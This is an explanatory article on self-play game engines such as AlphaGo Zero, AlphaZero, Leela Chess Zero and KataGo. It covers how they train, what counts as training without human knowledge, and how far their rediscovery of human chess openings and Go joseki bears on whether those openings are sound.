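# Self-play game engines and the rediscovery of human openings and concepts

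## How self-play engines learn and what opening theory is

A self-play game engine is a computer program that learns a board game by playing against itself. Programmers supply the rules and a learning method, and the program generates its own training data, with no human games to imitate. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the London company DeepMind, described AlphaGo Zero, the first such program to reach superhuman strength at Go. In 2017, after three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, a year earlier. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and volunteers have since built similar open engines.

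By then, people had studied all three games for centuries and had written a great deal about how to begin them. The engines arrived at much of this opening theory independently and discarded some of it. Whether agreement between the engines and human players shows that both have found something true about the game depends on how the engines learn and on what it means for an opening move to be right.

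### Openings and joseki

Opening theory is the recorded human knowledge of which first moves and replies are good. Chess players record it in a notation that labels each square with a letter (a to h, counting from White's left) and a number (1 to 8, counting from White's side). Pieces have capital letters, with N for the knight because K stands for the king, and a pawn move gives only the square. In 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, both sides move the pawn in front of the king two squares, White's knight attacks Black's pawn, Black's knight defends it, and White's bishop attacks that knight. This opening is called the Ruy Lopez, after a Spanish priest who wrote about it in the sixteenth century. If Black answers 1.e4 with 1...c5, the opening is the Sicilian Defence. The standard encyclopaedia sorts openings under 500 codes, from A00 to E99, and the main lines of some run past move twenty.

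Opening theory rests partly on results, since players drop lines that keep losing, and partly on analysis at home, lately with computers. A good part of it is fashion. The King's Gambit (1.e4 e5 2.f4) was a staple of nineteenth-century chess but is rare among grandmasters now. The Berlin Defence to the Ruy Lopez was considered solid and a little passive until Vladimir Kramnik used it to frustrate Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. Top players then took it up, although the rules of chess, and so the merits of the Berlin, had not changed.

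In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Play usually begins in the corners, where two edges of the board help enclose territory. Generations of professionals have worked out corner sequences, called joseki, that they consider fair to both sides. Often one player gets secure territory and the other gets a wall of stones facing the centre, which is useful later. The professionals' judgement of fairness covers only the corner, so a player still has to choose the joseki that suits the rest of the board. Black moves first, so White receives compensation, called komi, which was 7.5 points in AlphaGo Zero's matches, with the half point ruling out draws.

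### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

At the centre of AlphaGo Zero is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which the formulas write together as θ. The network takes in a position s (with a few moves of history) and returns two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The first output, p, is the policy, which gives a probability for each possible move. In Go, these are the 361 points and the option to pass. The second, v, is the value, an estimate of the game's result for the player to move. Silver and colleagues describe v as a probability of winning, but it ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0 means even chances and the probability of winning is (v + 1)/2. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

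The program does not simply play the move with the highest p. It first looks ahead. The classical way to do so is minimax, which, as Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains, means looking ahead as far as possible, trying all the moves and then choosing the best. Go has far too many continuations for that. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples the continuations and deliberately leaves most of them out. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations of this kind before each move in training. Every simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of continuations, at each step taking the move a with the largest sum Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

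U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found behind the move, P is the probability that the network's policy assigns to it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores. U is large for a move with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate, so Q determines the choice in the long run. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the resulting v is included in the average for every move on the path.

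After the last simulation, the search converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, with π(a) proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature parameter. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits; as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero played the first 30 moves of each training game at τ = 1 and the rest near 0. It also mixed random noise into the policy at the root of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move could be tried. Counts of openings in self-play games therefore reflect this deliberate randomness as well as the engine's own evaluation.

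The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. It stores each position with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The training process draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and if it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network in generating the self-play games. The program played 4.9 million games in the three-day run.

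### A search by hand

A hypothetical position with three candidate moves, A, B and C, shows how the search changes the probabilities. The policy gives the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c_puct is 1. Simulations through A, B and C always return values of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3, respectively, for the player to move. (In a real search the values vary, since each simulation reaches a new position.) An untried move has Q = 0. At the first simulation all the scores are 0, and the tie goes to A, the move with the highest policy probability.

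| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.760 | 0.173 | B |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 | B |
| 6 | 0.547 | 0.668 | 0.224 | B |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.245 | B |
| 8 | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.265 | B |
| 9 | 0.666 | 0.621 | 0.283 | A |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.629 | 0.300 | B |

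In the third line, for instance, the search has already made two visits, both to A, so every U includes the factor √2 ≈ 1.414. A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.414/3 = 0.383, while B, still untried, scores 0 + 0.3 × 1.414/1 = 0.424 and gets its first visit. That visit returns 0.5, and B mostly scores higher from then on. After ten simulations A has three visits and B has seven, so at τ = 1 the search turns the network's policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into a π of (0.3, 0.7, 0), which ranks B above A.

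The ten simulations never visited C, so they would have missed even a brilliant follow-up to it. The score of an untried move grows with the square root of the total visits, so a longer search eventually tries C, here after about thirty simulations, but a move with a policy probability near zero can go untried for a very long time.

### What the network is fitted to

The adjustment of the weights minimises a single quantity, the loss:

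l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the estimated result with the actual one. If the network gave the example position v = 0.2 and the player to move won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64; after a loss it would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. A single game gives the network little information, but over a hundred games from similar positions, with 60 wins and 40 losses, the v that minimizes the average of this term is 0.2, the mean result.

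The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the policy is from the search probabilities, so reducing it trains the network to match the search's results. For the example it is −(0.3 × ln 0.6 + 0.7 × ln 0.3) ≈ 1.00. If training moved p to (0.3, 0.7, 0), the term would fall to 0.61, its minimum for this π. The next time the position came up, the search would start with B as the favourite and could use its simulations to look further ahead.

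The third term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising individual games. The target z comes from the rules, and π comes from a search that the network itself guides, so nothing in the formula refers to human opinion.

### The value of a position, and its best moves

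What the network estimates is not the same as the truth about a position. The truth, in these games, has an exact definition. Take all the finished positions and label each by the rules: +1 if the player to move has won, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Then take the positions from which every legal move leads to a labelled one. Their value is the best result that the mover can force:

V(s) = max over moves a of −V(s after a)

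The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for one side is bad for the other. Working backwards like this, which game theorists call backward induction, eventually labels every position, including the first. It works because the games are finite (given rules against endless repetition) and involve neither chance nor hidden information. The label is the position's game-theoretic value, the result when both sides play perfectly, meaning that neither ever chooses a move that lowers the value for itself. Nobody can carry out the whole computation for chess or full-sized Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) repeats the common belief that the starting position in chess is a draw.

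Every chess position has exactly one game-theoretic value, but it may have several best moves. If moves A and B both lead to a draw and C loses, the position is a draw, and A and B are equally correct. If chess is a draw, every first move that keeps the draw is a best move, very likely including 1.e4, 1.d4 and quite a few others. An engine and a grandmaster who open differently may therefore both be right. This also makes it harder to treat their agreement as a sign of truth. If ten moves are equally good and both choose the same one, the game-theoretic value cannot explain the choice, because it is the same for all ten.

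Training does separate equally sound openings, since v estimates the average result between players who make mistakes. Suppose a position is a draw with perfect play, but the engine's own games from it end in 30 wins, 60 draws and 10 losses for the side to move. The training loss then pulls v towards 0.2, although the true value is 0. An opening that is hard for the opponent to play can thus rank above one that is equally sound. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note a related practical limit in *Chessformer*: even the best possible network could not predict every move choice in self-play games, partly because some positions have several best moves.

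### The engines

AlphaGo Zero (2017) played only Go. Besides the three-day training run, it had a forty-day run with a larger network and 29 million games. The program from the longer run beat AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version whose training had begun with human games, by 89 to 11.

AlphaZero, published as a preprint in December 2017 and a journal article a year later, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each. In chess and shogi a draw counts as z = 0, so v estimates the expected result rather than the probability of winning. Silver and colleagues also dropped the 55% test and continually updated a single network for each game. AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, and lost none. Stockfish evaluated positions using features chosen by people. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second,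 compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

DeepMind released neither program, and outsiders rebuilt them. Leela Zero, which the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in late 2017, reproduced AlphaGo Zero with computing time from volunteers. Facebook's AI researchers built their own reimplementation, ELF OpenGo (2018), and published its code and trained network.

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, grew out of Leela Zero in 2018 and is an open recreation of AlphaZero for chess. Its first networks were convolutional, like DeepMind's. In a convolutional network, each square exchanges information only with its neighbours at every step, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets any square draw directly on any other. The project's first transformer, in August 2022, was about level with its best convolutional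 network. By February 2024, the fourth, BT4, was 270 Elo points stronger than that network when both played from the policy without search, according to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024). (A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.) Monroe and colleagues measured a gain of over 100 points with search. They also found that transformers trained on games from convolutional networks became practically as strong as those trained on games from other transformers, so the quality of the searched play mattered, not the kind of network that produced it.

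Lc0's *Best Networks*, the project's own list, puts a version of BT4 first, as its entry for competitions in early 2026. Progress has slowed since. Jung (2026), in *Lc0 Status Update*, shared the project's April update on a German chess forum. According to the update, training has been interrupted at times since January, after a storage server went offline, and attempts to train BT4 further have only returned it to its previous strength. Lc0 is still close to the top. It was runner-up to Stockfish in the 2025 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between engines, but missed the final of the following season, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

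KataGo, which David Wu first released in 2019, is the leading open Go engine. It predicts the winner, the score and who will own each point, and one network handles many board sizes and rule sets. Its public training run began in November 2020, and by mid-November 2026 volunteers had contributed more than 106 million games. Most were pure self-play games, but some started from positions taken from elsewhere. KataGo adopted transformers later than Lc0. The first ones entered the run on 25 August 2026, and their training was going well by mid-September. The developers suspect that a fault in training still holds the new networks back, and they are testing fixes.

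## What it means to be trained without human games

People can influence a self-play engine even if its loss formula, like AlphaGo Zero's, contains no human opinion. Programs had learned chess, draughts and backgammon from their own games long before 2017, but Silver and colleagues point out that the programs' designers also supplied handcrafted input features and, in some cases, piece values or existing programs as opponents.

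Training "without human games" could exclude up to four things. At minimum, no human games are used as training data, so the network never learns to predict a move because a person played it. A stricter version also keeps human strategic features out of the input. The network receives the positions of the stones or pieces, but not quantities that players have found important, such as whether a group of stones can escape capture. Training could also exclude human positions as starting points, so that every game begins from the empty board or the initial position. The fourth is human choice of settings and architecture (the design of the network), which no engine excludes.

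Of these inputs, only human games pass on human opinions about which moves are good. If an engine learns from human games and then opens as people do, the resemblance is little evidence of the openings' merits. Features, starting positions and settings affect which patterns the engine detects and how quickly it learns. They have less effect on how it evaluates moves, but can still affect what it finds.

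### AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors

The earlier versions of AlphaGo began with human games. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, had separate policy and value networks. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play, and the value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, worked in much the same way. AlphaGo Master had the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human data, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end with a simple policy. AlphaGo Zero used none of these three and beat Master 89–11, which shows that a program can do without them, but not how much each one helped or hurt.

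Silver and colleagues listed all the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero at the start. It included the rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move and score finished games. A game ended when both players passed, or after 722 moves. The program used the Tromp-Taylor rules for scoring in training. These are a precise formulation suited to computers, whereas the Chinese, Japanese and Korean methods are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. The matches used Chinese rules.

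The other two items on the list are the board's grid structure and the game's symmetries. The network received each position as a 19 by 19 image, so its structure matched the grid. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change which moves are good, so the training data included every rotation and reflection of each position, and the search evaluated one chosen at random. What the program learned about a sequence in one corner therefore carried over to the other three. Swapping the colours changes only who receives komi, so the network always received the board from the viewpoint of the player to move.

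Silver and colleagues state that the program used no other knowledge of the game. It was allowed to fill in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. This is usually a terrible move, and all earlier programs ruled it out. Unlike that program, AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections of the board, because chess and shogi lack those symmetries.

Human choices still shaped AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind took the network design from image recognition and chose training settings to suit it. An automatic procedure tuned the search constants using a network from a preliminary run, and the team repeated the tuning before the forty-day run. The tuning rewarded strength in self-play, not resemblance to human play. Silver and colleagues used human games for comparison, but not to train AlphaGo Zero. They trained a separate network on games from the online server KGS and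 measured how well both networks predicted professional moves.

### KataGo's inputs and extra targets

KataGo also started from random play and learned from its own games, as Wu (2020) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, but its network received more than the stones. For each point of the board, the input contained 18 yes-or-no features, and half of them were specific to Go:

- Three features marked stones with one, two or three liberties. Liberties are the empty points next to a group of connected stones, and a group with none left comes off the board.
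- Four concerned ladders, in which one player threatens capture with every move and the other cannot get away. They marked the stones that a ladder could capture, now or in the previous two turns, and the moves that would catch the opponent in one.
- Two marked each player's pass-alive areas, which are safe even if their owner passes on every turn.

A short program can compute all nine of these input features from the rules. They do not include whether capturing a group is a good idea or where to play in an empty corner. Humans contributed the knowledge that liberties and ladders are worth computing. KataGo's understanding of ladders therefore cannot count as a rediscovery, while AlphaGo Zero's can, because it had to work them out from the stones alone and did so only late in training.

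KataGo's network was also trained to predict the final score, the owner of each point on the board, and the opponent's next move. Wu added the ownership target because the result of a game alone teaches the network very little. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership target shows where the prediction was wrong. The rules settle both score and ownership at the end of the game, so neither target contains a human judgement. However, KataGo's search gives some weight to a larger winning margin, which AlphaGo Zero ignored, so when several moves win, KataGo may choose the one that wins by more.

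Wu measured the effect of these additions by removing them one at a time in training runs of about two days. Without the Go-specific features and two small rules that shorten finished games, the program was 161 Elo points weaker after the same amount of computation and needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach a given strength. Without the ownership and score targets, it was 190 points weaker and needed 1.65 times as much training. Human knowledge of the game thus made learning faster, but AlphaGo Zero had already become superhuman without it.

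Human games had a more indirect influence on KataGo's design. According to KataGo's training history, ownership prediction and global pooling came out of earlier experiments, mostly with networks that learned from professional games. Global pooling lets the network combine information from the whole board. The professional games helped Wu choose the architecture, although KataGo itself never trained on them. This qualifies KataGo's independence from human games, but only slightly for the question of openings. Both components also proved useful in Wu's self-play tests, which judged them by whether they helped KataGo win.

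### Positions from outside

KataGo's major run of 2020 lasted 157 training days. The developers call the first 117 days "clean" and "semi-zero" because they used the special inputs and targets but no outside data. In the last 40 days they tried outside data in limited ways, with mixed results. The strongest network was rated 1,687 Elo on day 117 and 1,690 about four weeks later. The top rating then rose to 1,919 by the end of the run, which the developers attribute to a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights). But the ratings came mainly from games between KataGo networks, so they would hardly reflect better play in positions that such networks seldom reach.

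KataGo's developers trained the networks released as *Experimental Neural Nets* with about 5–10% human and other external data. This data supplied either starting positions for self-play games or "hint" positions, where the search has to look more deeply at a possibly good but unexpected move. One aim was to better understand the flying dagger, a notoriously complicated joseki. After the starting position, KataGo chose the moves for both sides and the rules determined the result, as in any other training game.

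Such a position supplies a question and not an answer. The outside source affects which positions occur, while the search probabilities π and the result z still come from self-play. Averaged over the training data, the loss is

L = Σ_s d(s) · l(s)

where d(s) is the share of the data that position s makes up and l(s) is the average loss there. Human positions change d. If the network could fit every position separately, the best policy and value for a position, given the same searches and results, would not depend on how often it came up. A real network has limited capacity and has to compromise, so it becomes more accurate on the positions that it sees often, perhaps at some cost elsewhere. This fits the developers' remark that the new networks might be slightly weaker in ordinary self-play, because they had to learn more kinds of shapes.

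Hints go somewhat further, since they direct attention to a particular move, but that move's weight in π still depends on the values the search finds. In the worked example of the search, ten simulations never reached move C. Suppose a hint forces one visit to C. If the visit returns −0.3, C scores about −0.13 and the search goes back to A and B, which score 0.60 and 0.62. If C is brilliant and the visit returns 0.9, its score is 1.07 and the search concentrates on it from then on.

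A 2019 experiment shows how much the choice of starting position can matter in training. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is reputed to be the hardest Go problem ever composed, and engines had almost completely failed at it. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post from the trading firm where Wu worked, KataGo then trained on the problem for a week, with about 70% of its games starting from it. KataGo received no information about which moves people thought were best or how they judged any position. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics that human analysts had found, but it found one of the strangest, a move called the guzumi, only in the last few days. The best human line had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo found new moves and evaluated the position as a win for White by 1 or 2. Early human study supported the new moves but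 was not conclusive.

The disagreement is good evidence that training from the positions did not make KataGo adopt the human verdict. The agreement is harder to interpret, because five sixths of the games from the problem began at positions from earlier human solutions or KataGo's own early lines. KataGo therefore had more practice with moves people had already considered than with most alternatives. Jane Street left open whether an engine trained only from the problem's initial position would explore enough to find the same moves.

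Training on outside positions therefore weakens the claim that an engine discovered an opening much more than the claim that it evaluated the opening independently. If KataGo rates a joseki highly after training from positions that contain it, the rating still rests on search and game results, but the engine did not find the joseki unaided. The clean networks are better evidence of what self-play finds from an empty board.

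The public run, which continues from the end of the 2020 run, kept using outside data. KataGo's developers say that this data is not necessary for top-level play, but that it helps mildly against some opponents and noticeably when people analyse their own games. They recommend the earlier networks to users who care about "theoretical purity". Later sources of positions include attacks on KataGo of the kind that FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* documents. According to KataGo's training site, the run also began in April 2026 to generate games with a network from the Go company ZhiziGo and an outside contributor, who had used additional training data.

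### Leela Chess Zero and tablebases

Leela Chess Zero's documentation defines "zero" as the absence of all human knowledge except the rules. This excludes even the principle that having more pieces than the opponent is good. The network's training games come from self-play on volunteers' computers. Contributors also use these games to train further networks by "supervised learning", according to a project announcement that Birchfield (2021) reproduced in *Leela data publicly available for use*. The examples in this case are the engine's own games, although the term often refers to learning from human examples.

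Some of the game results used in training came from tablebases rather than self-play. The network that won season 15 of the Top Chess Engine Championship had extra training with "tablebase rescoring", according to Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training* (2019). A tablebase lists the exact value of every position with few pieces, in this case up to seven. If one side misplays a drawn rook ending and loses a self-play game, the recorded result for that side is −1, but rescoring replaces it with 0, the result of perfect play.

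Correcting game results with tablebases adds no human opinion, because programs compute tablebases by working backwards from the rules. But the corrections come from outside the engine's own games. If a network has trained on corrected results, its accuracy in those endgames no longer shows what self-play alone can learn. The developers also tried using tablebases to favour moves that make quicker progress in won endings, which would have added information about moves as well as results. They later switched this off because it worked badly with another setting.

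A further experiment relied less on game results. It replaced the value target z, the result of the game, with (1 − λ)z + λq, where q is the search's evaluation of the position and λ is the weight on that evaluation. With λ = 0.5, a position that the search evaluated at 0.4 for a player who went on to lose (z = −1) would have a target of −0.3. The resulting network was about as strong as its predecessor.

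In 2019 the developers also set up a trial in which training games started from a fixed opening book, a prepared collection of opening moves. They considered doing the same in the next large run, possibly with a book the engine generated itself, to appease what they called "zero" activists. An external book would raise the same issue as KataGo's outside positions, but more directly, because the comparison with human theory is about opening choices.

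Not every run starts from scratch, either. The run of April 2022, called T80, started from a network that a contributor had trained on games from the preceding run, T79. This brought in no human games, but it means that the two runs did not arrive independently at whatever they have in common. Similarly, Wu notes that the Go engine Leela Zero used some training data from ELF OpenGo's networks.

| Engine | Human games as training data | Human strategic features as inputs | Human positions as starting points | Human choice of settings and architecture |
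|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes, at the start | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Yes |
| KataGo, up to day 117 of the 2020 run | No | Yes: liberties, ladders, pass-alive areas | No | Yes, with help from experiments on professional games |
| KataGo, experimental networks of 2020 | No: moves and results from self-play | Yes, as before | Yes, within the 5–10% of outside data | Yes, as before |
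| Leela Chess Zero | No, but tablebases corrected some results | No | Opening-book trial in 2019 | Yes |

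## Which human openings the engines found

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained without human games, features or starting positions, so any human opening they used came from self-play. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero discovered joseki that professionals use, and in the AlphaZero papers they make a similar claim about chess openings. But "discovered" can mean at least four things.

An engine can be said to have found a human opening in four senses. The weakest is occurrence, which means that the line came up at least once in the training games. Frequency means that the program played the line often at some stage of training. Final preference means that the fully trained program still chooses the line over the alternatives. Soundness means that, by the engine's own estimate, neither side loses anything noticeable by playing the line.

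An opening that is missing from an engine's late games may still be sound, because a position can have several best moves and the engine may prefer another. Occurrence alone doesn't show that an engine prefers an opening, since a program that tries moves at random will sometimes play a human opening by luck.

### Joseki in AlphaGo Zero's training games

Silver and colleagues picked five joseki common in professional play, each six to twelve moves long, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. They dated each joseki by its first appearance in the three-day training run, which shows only that it occurred. They counted mirror images and appearances in any corner.

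By a rough calculation, even one appearance of a given six-move joseki in AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million self-play games is unlikely to be chance. If both players placed their stones at random, and a corner is treated as a square of 9 by 9 points, the chance that the first six stones in a corner would land on six given points in the right order is 1/(81 × 80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76), or one in 234 billion. Allowing for the mirror image doubles this chance, counting all four corners quadruples it, and requiring the colours to alternate divides it by 32. The joseki would therefore appear in about one random game in 935 billion. A given three-move sequence, however, would appear about 19 times in 4.9 million random games.

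Luck alone therefore cannot explain the five joseki, but a weak tendency to play the right moves could. If a half-trained program gives each of the six moves a probability of 10%, the joseki appears in one corner in a million. With four corners in each of 4.9 million games, it would appear about 20 times. Its first appearance shows that the program had begun to give all six moves probabilities well above chance, but other moves may still have had higher probabilities.

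Silver and colleagues also charted how often each of five joseki appeared during training. The vertical axes end at values from 0.000025 to 0.004, depending on the joseki. The captions do not define the frequency, but it is probably a share of games or of corners. AlphaGo Zero generated its games in rounds of 25,000, so as a share of games, 0.004 would be 100 games per round, and 0.000025 would be less than one. As a share of corners, the counts would be four times as high. Either way, none of the five joseki appeared in as many as 2% of games at any point in training.

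Tiny numbers like these can be expected because long sequences are rare even when a program often plays each move in them. If it picks the joseki move 40% of the time at each step, a six-move joseki has a frequency of 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004 and a twelve-move one a frequency of 0.4¹² ≈ 0.00002. Length alone could produce nearly the whole range in the charts. A bigger problem is that Silver and colleagues chose the five joseki themselves and did not list common ones that never appeared, so we can't calculate what share of common joseki the program found.

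"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" shows five corner sequences, each of which was the one AlphaGo Zero played most at some stage of its training. At 10 hours it was a weak corner move, probably the sequence that the charts label "1-1 point", after the outermost point of the corner, where a stone achieves almost nothing. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player takes the corner from underneath an opposing stone by playing on the third line from both edges. Professionals also often play this joseki (standard corner sequence), but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a new variation.

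A sequence could be the favourite even if it was rarely played. Silver and colleagues charted the frequency of these five sequences and the new variation, and three of the six charts end at 0.0006 or lower. If the frequency is a share of games, at least two of the favourites led the list with no more than about 15 games in a round of 25,000. The human version of the 3-3 invasion passes the test of frequency but not the test of final preference. The charts don't show whether AlphaGo Zero still evaluated that version as sound, because a bad corner move and a good joseki with a slightly better alternative would both rise and then fall in frequency.

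After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero went greedily for captures, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours its play showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups can survive, and a game from hour 70 was a balanced contest that White won by half a point. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, which surprised Silver and colleagues because ladders are among the first things people learn. A ladder can run across the whole board, and the player has to see where it ends to know whether it works. Some human joseki are playable only if a particular ladder works, so AlphaGo Zero may have played joseki moves before it could recognise one of the main reasons for choosing or avoiding them.

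### Agreement with professional moves

Counting named joseki leaves out most of the game. Silver and colleagues also measured how often a network's most probable move, without search, matched the move a professional had played. They tested two AlphaGo Zero networks, with 20 and 40 blocks (groups of layers), and the 20-block comparison network trained on KGS games, most of them played by amateurs.

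| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, forty days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained to imitate people matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a player choosing at random among 250 empty points. Professionals differ among themselves, which is part of why the score wasn't higher and why nobody should expect one near 100%. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network reached nine tenths of the imitating network's score without having seen a human game. The larger network, which had more training, matched professionals slightly more often than the smaller one. Size and training time both changed, so their effects can't be separated, but the comparison gives no sign that further training made AlphaGo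 Zero play less like humans.

The error in the last column is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual result, where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. Calling every position even would give an error of 0.25. The imitator's error of 0.207 is 17% lower than that, and AlphaGo Zero's 0.177 is 29% lower. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the table is clear. So AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of professional games better than the imitator did, even though it was worse at predicting the professionals' moves.

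This suggests that some of AlphaGo Zero's disagreements with professionals were improvements, but the imitator's larger error may be partly due to how it was trained. Silver and colleagues gave the value term a weight of only 0.01 because the imitator otherwise tended to memorise results. The match rate also covers whole games, including recaptures and other replies that hardly any player would miss, so it doesn't measure agreement about openings. It also doesn't distinguish a professional's mistake from a choice between two equally good moves. AlphaGo Zero was clearly the stronger player, since it beat the program that used the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training.

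### Twelve chess openings

Silver and colleagues took every chess opening that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database, twelve in all, and measured AlphaZero's use of each in its training games. AlphaZero discovered all twelve and played each frequently during self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues repeat the finding in their December 2018 journal article, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

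Finding all twelve openings is better evidence than finding five selected joseki, but the openings vary greatly in length. The English Opening is a single move, 1.c4, and White has 20 legal first moves, so random players would choose it about 2.2 million times in the 44 million games of AlphaZero's chess training. Only how often AlphaZero played it can therefore count as evidence. The version of the Ruy Lopez on the list takes three moves by each side. With roughly 30 legal moves at each turn after each side's first, random players would need over 300 million games to produce it once.

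AlphaZero did not keep all twelve. It played some, such as the French and the Caro-Kann, more often early in training and then less often, so they meet the test of frequency but not that of final preference. Ten games that Silver and colleagues published from the match against Stockfish give some evidence of what the trained program preferred. It had White in eight of them and opened with 1.d4 six times and 1.Nf3 twice, never with 1.e4. In both games with Black it met the Ruy Lopez with the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, rather than the 3...a6 on the list. The ten games are all wins against one opponent, chosen as examples, so they can't show how often AlphaZero played each opening. But all of them began with a recognised human opening: six Queen's Indians, two French Defences (with AlphaZero as White) and the two Berlins.

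The paper's strongest evidence that AlphaZero agreed with human theory may be how it continued the openings. Silver and colleagues placed the trained AlphaZero in each of the twelve openings and recorded the line it considered best for both sides. It was free to leave human theory but mostly followed it for several more moves. After 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6, it continued 3.d4 cxd4 4.Nxd4 Nf6 5.Nc3 a6 (x marks a capture), which is the Najdorf Variation of the Sicilian, one of the most heavily analysed lines in chess. From the Ruy Lopez, it reached the main line, called the Closed Defence, with some moves in a different order.

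The list includes the King's Indian Defence, given as 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 g6 3.Nc3. King's Indian players continue with 3...Bg7, but AlphaZero preferred 3...d5, which turns the opening into the Grünfeld Defence. The listed position may therefore have been common in its training games even if AlphaZero did not rate the King's Indian itself highly. The Grünfeld is also a human opening, so AlphaZero had still arrived at human theory.

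### What the matches say about soundness

Silver and colleagues also had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish from each opening, 50 with each colour. As ChessBase (2018) pointed out, this brought the total to 1,300 games, although the press mostly reported the 100 without a set opening.

| Opening | Starting moves | AlphaZero as White: won / drawn / lost | AlphaZero as Black: won / drawn / lost |
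|---|---|---|---|
| English Opening | 1.c4 | 20 / 30 / 0 | 8 / 40 / 2 |
| Queen's Gambit | 1.d4 d5 2.c4 | 16 / 34 / 0 | 1 / 47 / 2 |
| Queen's Pawn Game | 1.d4 Nf6 2.Nf3 | 24 / 26 / 0 | 3 / 47 / 0 |
| Queen's Pawn Game | 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 | 17 / 33 / 0 | 5 / 44 / 1 |
| King's Indian Defence | 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 g6 3.Nc3 | 16 / 34 / 0 | 0 / 48 / 2 |
| French Defence | 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 | 39 / 11 / 0 | 4 / 46 / 0 |
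| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 | 17 / 32 / 1 | 4 / 43 / 3 |
| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 Nc6 | 11 / 39 / 0 | 3 / 46 / 1 |
| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 e6 | 17 / 31 / 2 | 3 / 40 / 7 |
| Ruy Lopez | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 | 27 / 22 / 1 | 6 / 44 / 0 |
| Caro-Kann Defence | 1.e4 c6 | 25 / 25 / 0 | 4 / 45 / 1 |
| Réti Opening | 1.Nf3 Nf6 | 13 / 36 / 1 | 7 / 43 / 0 |

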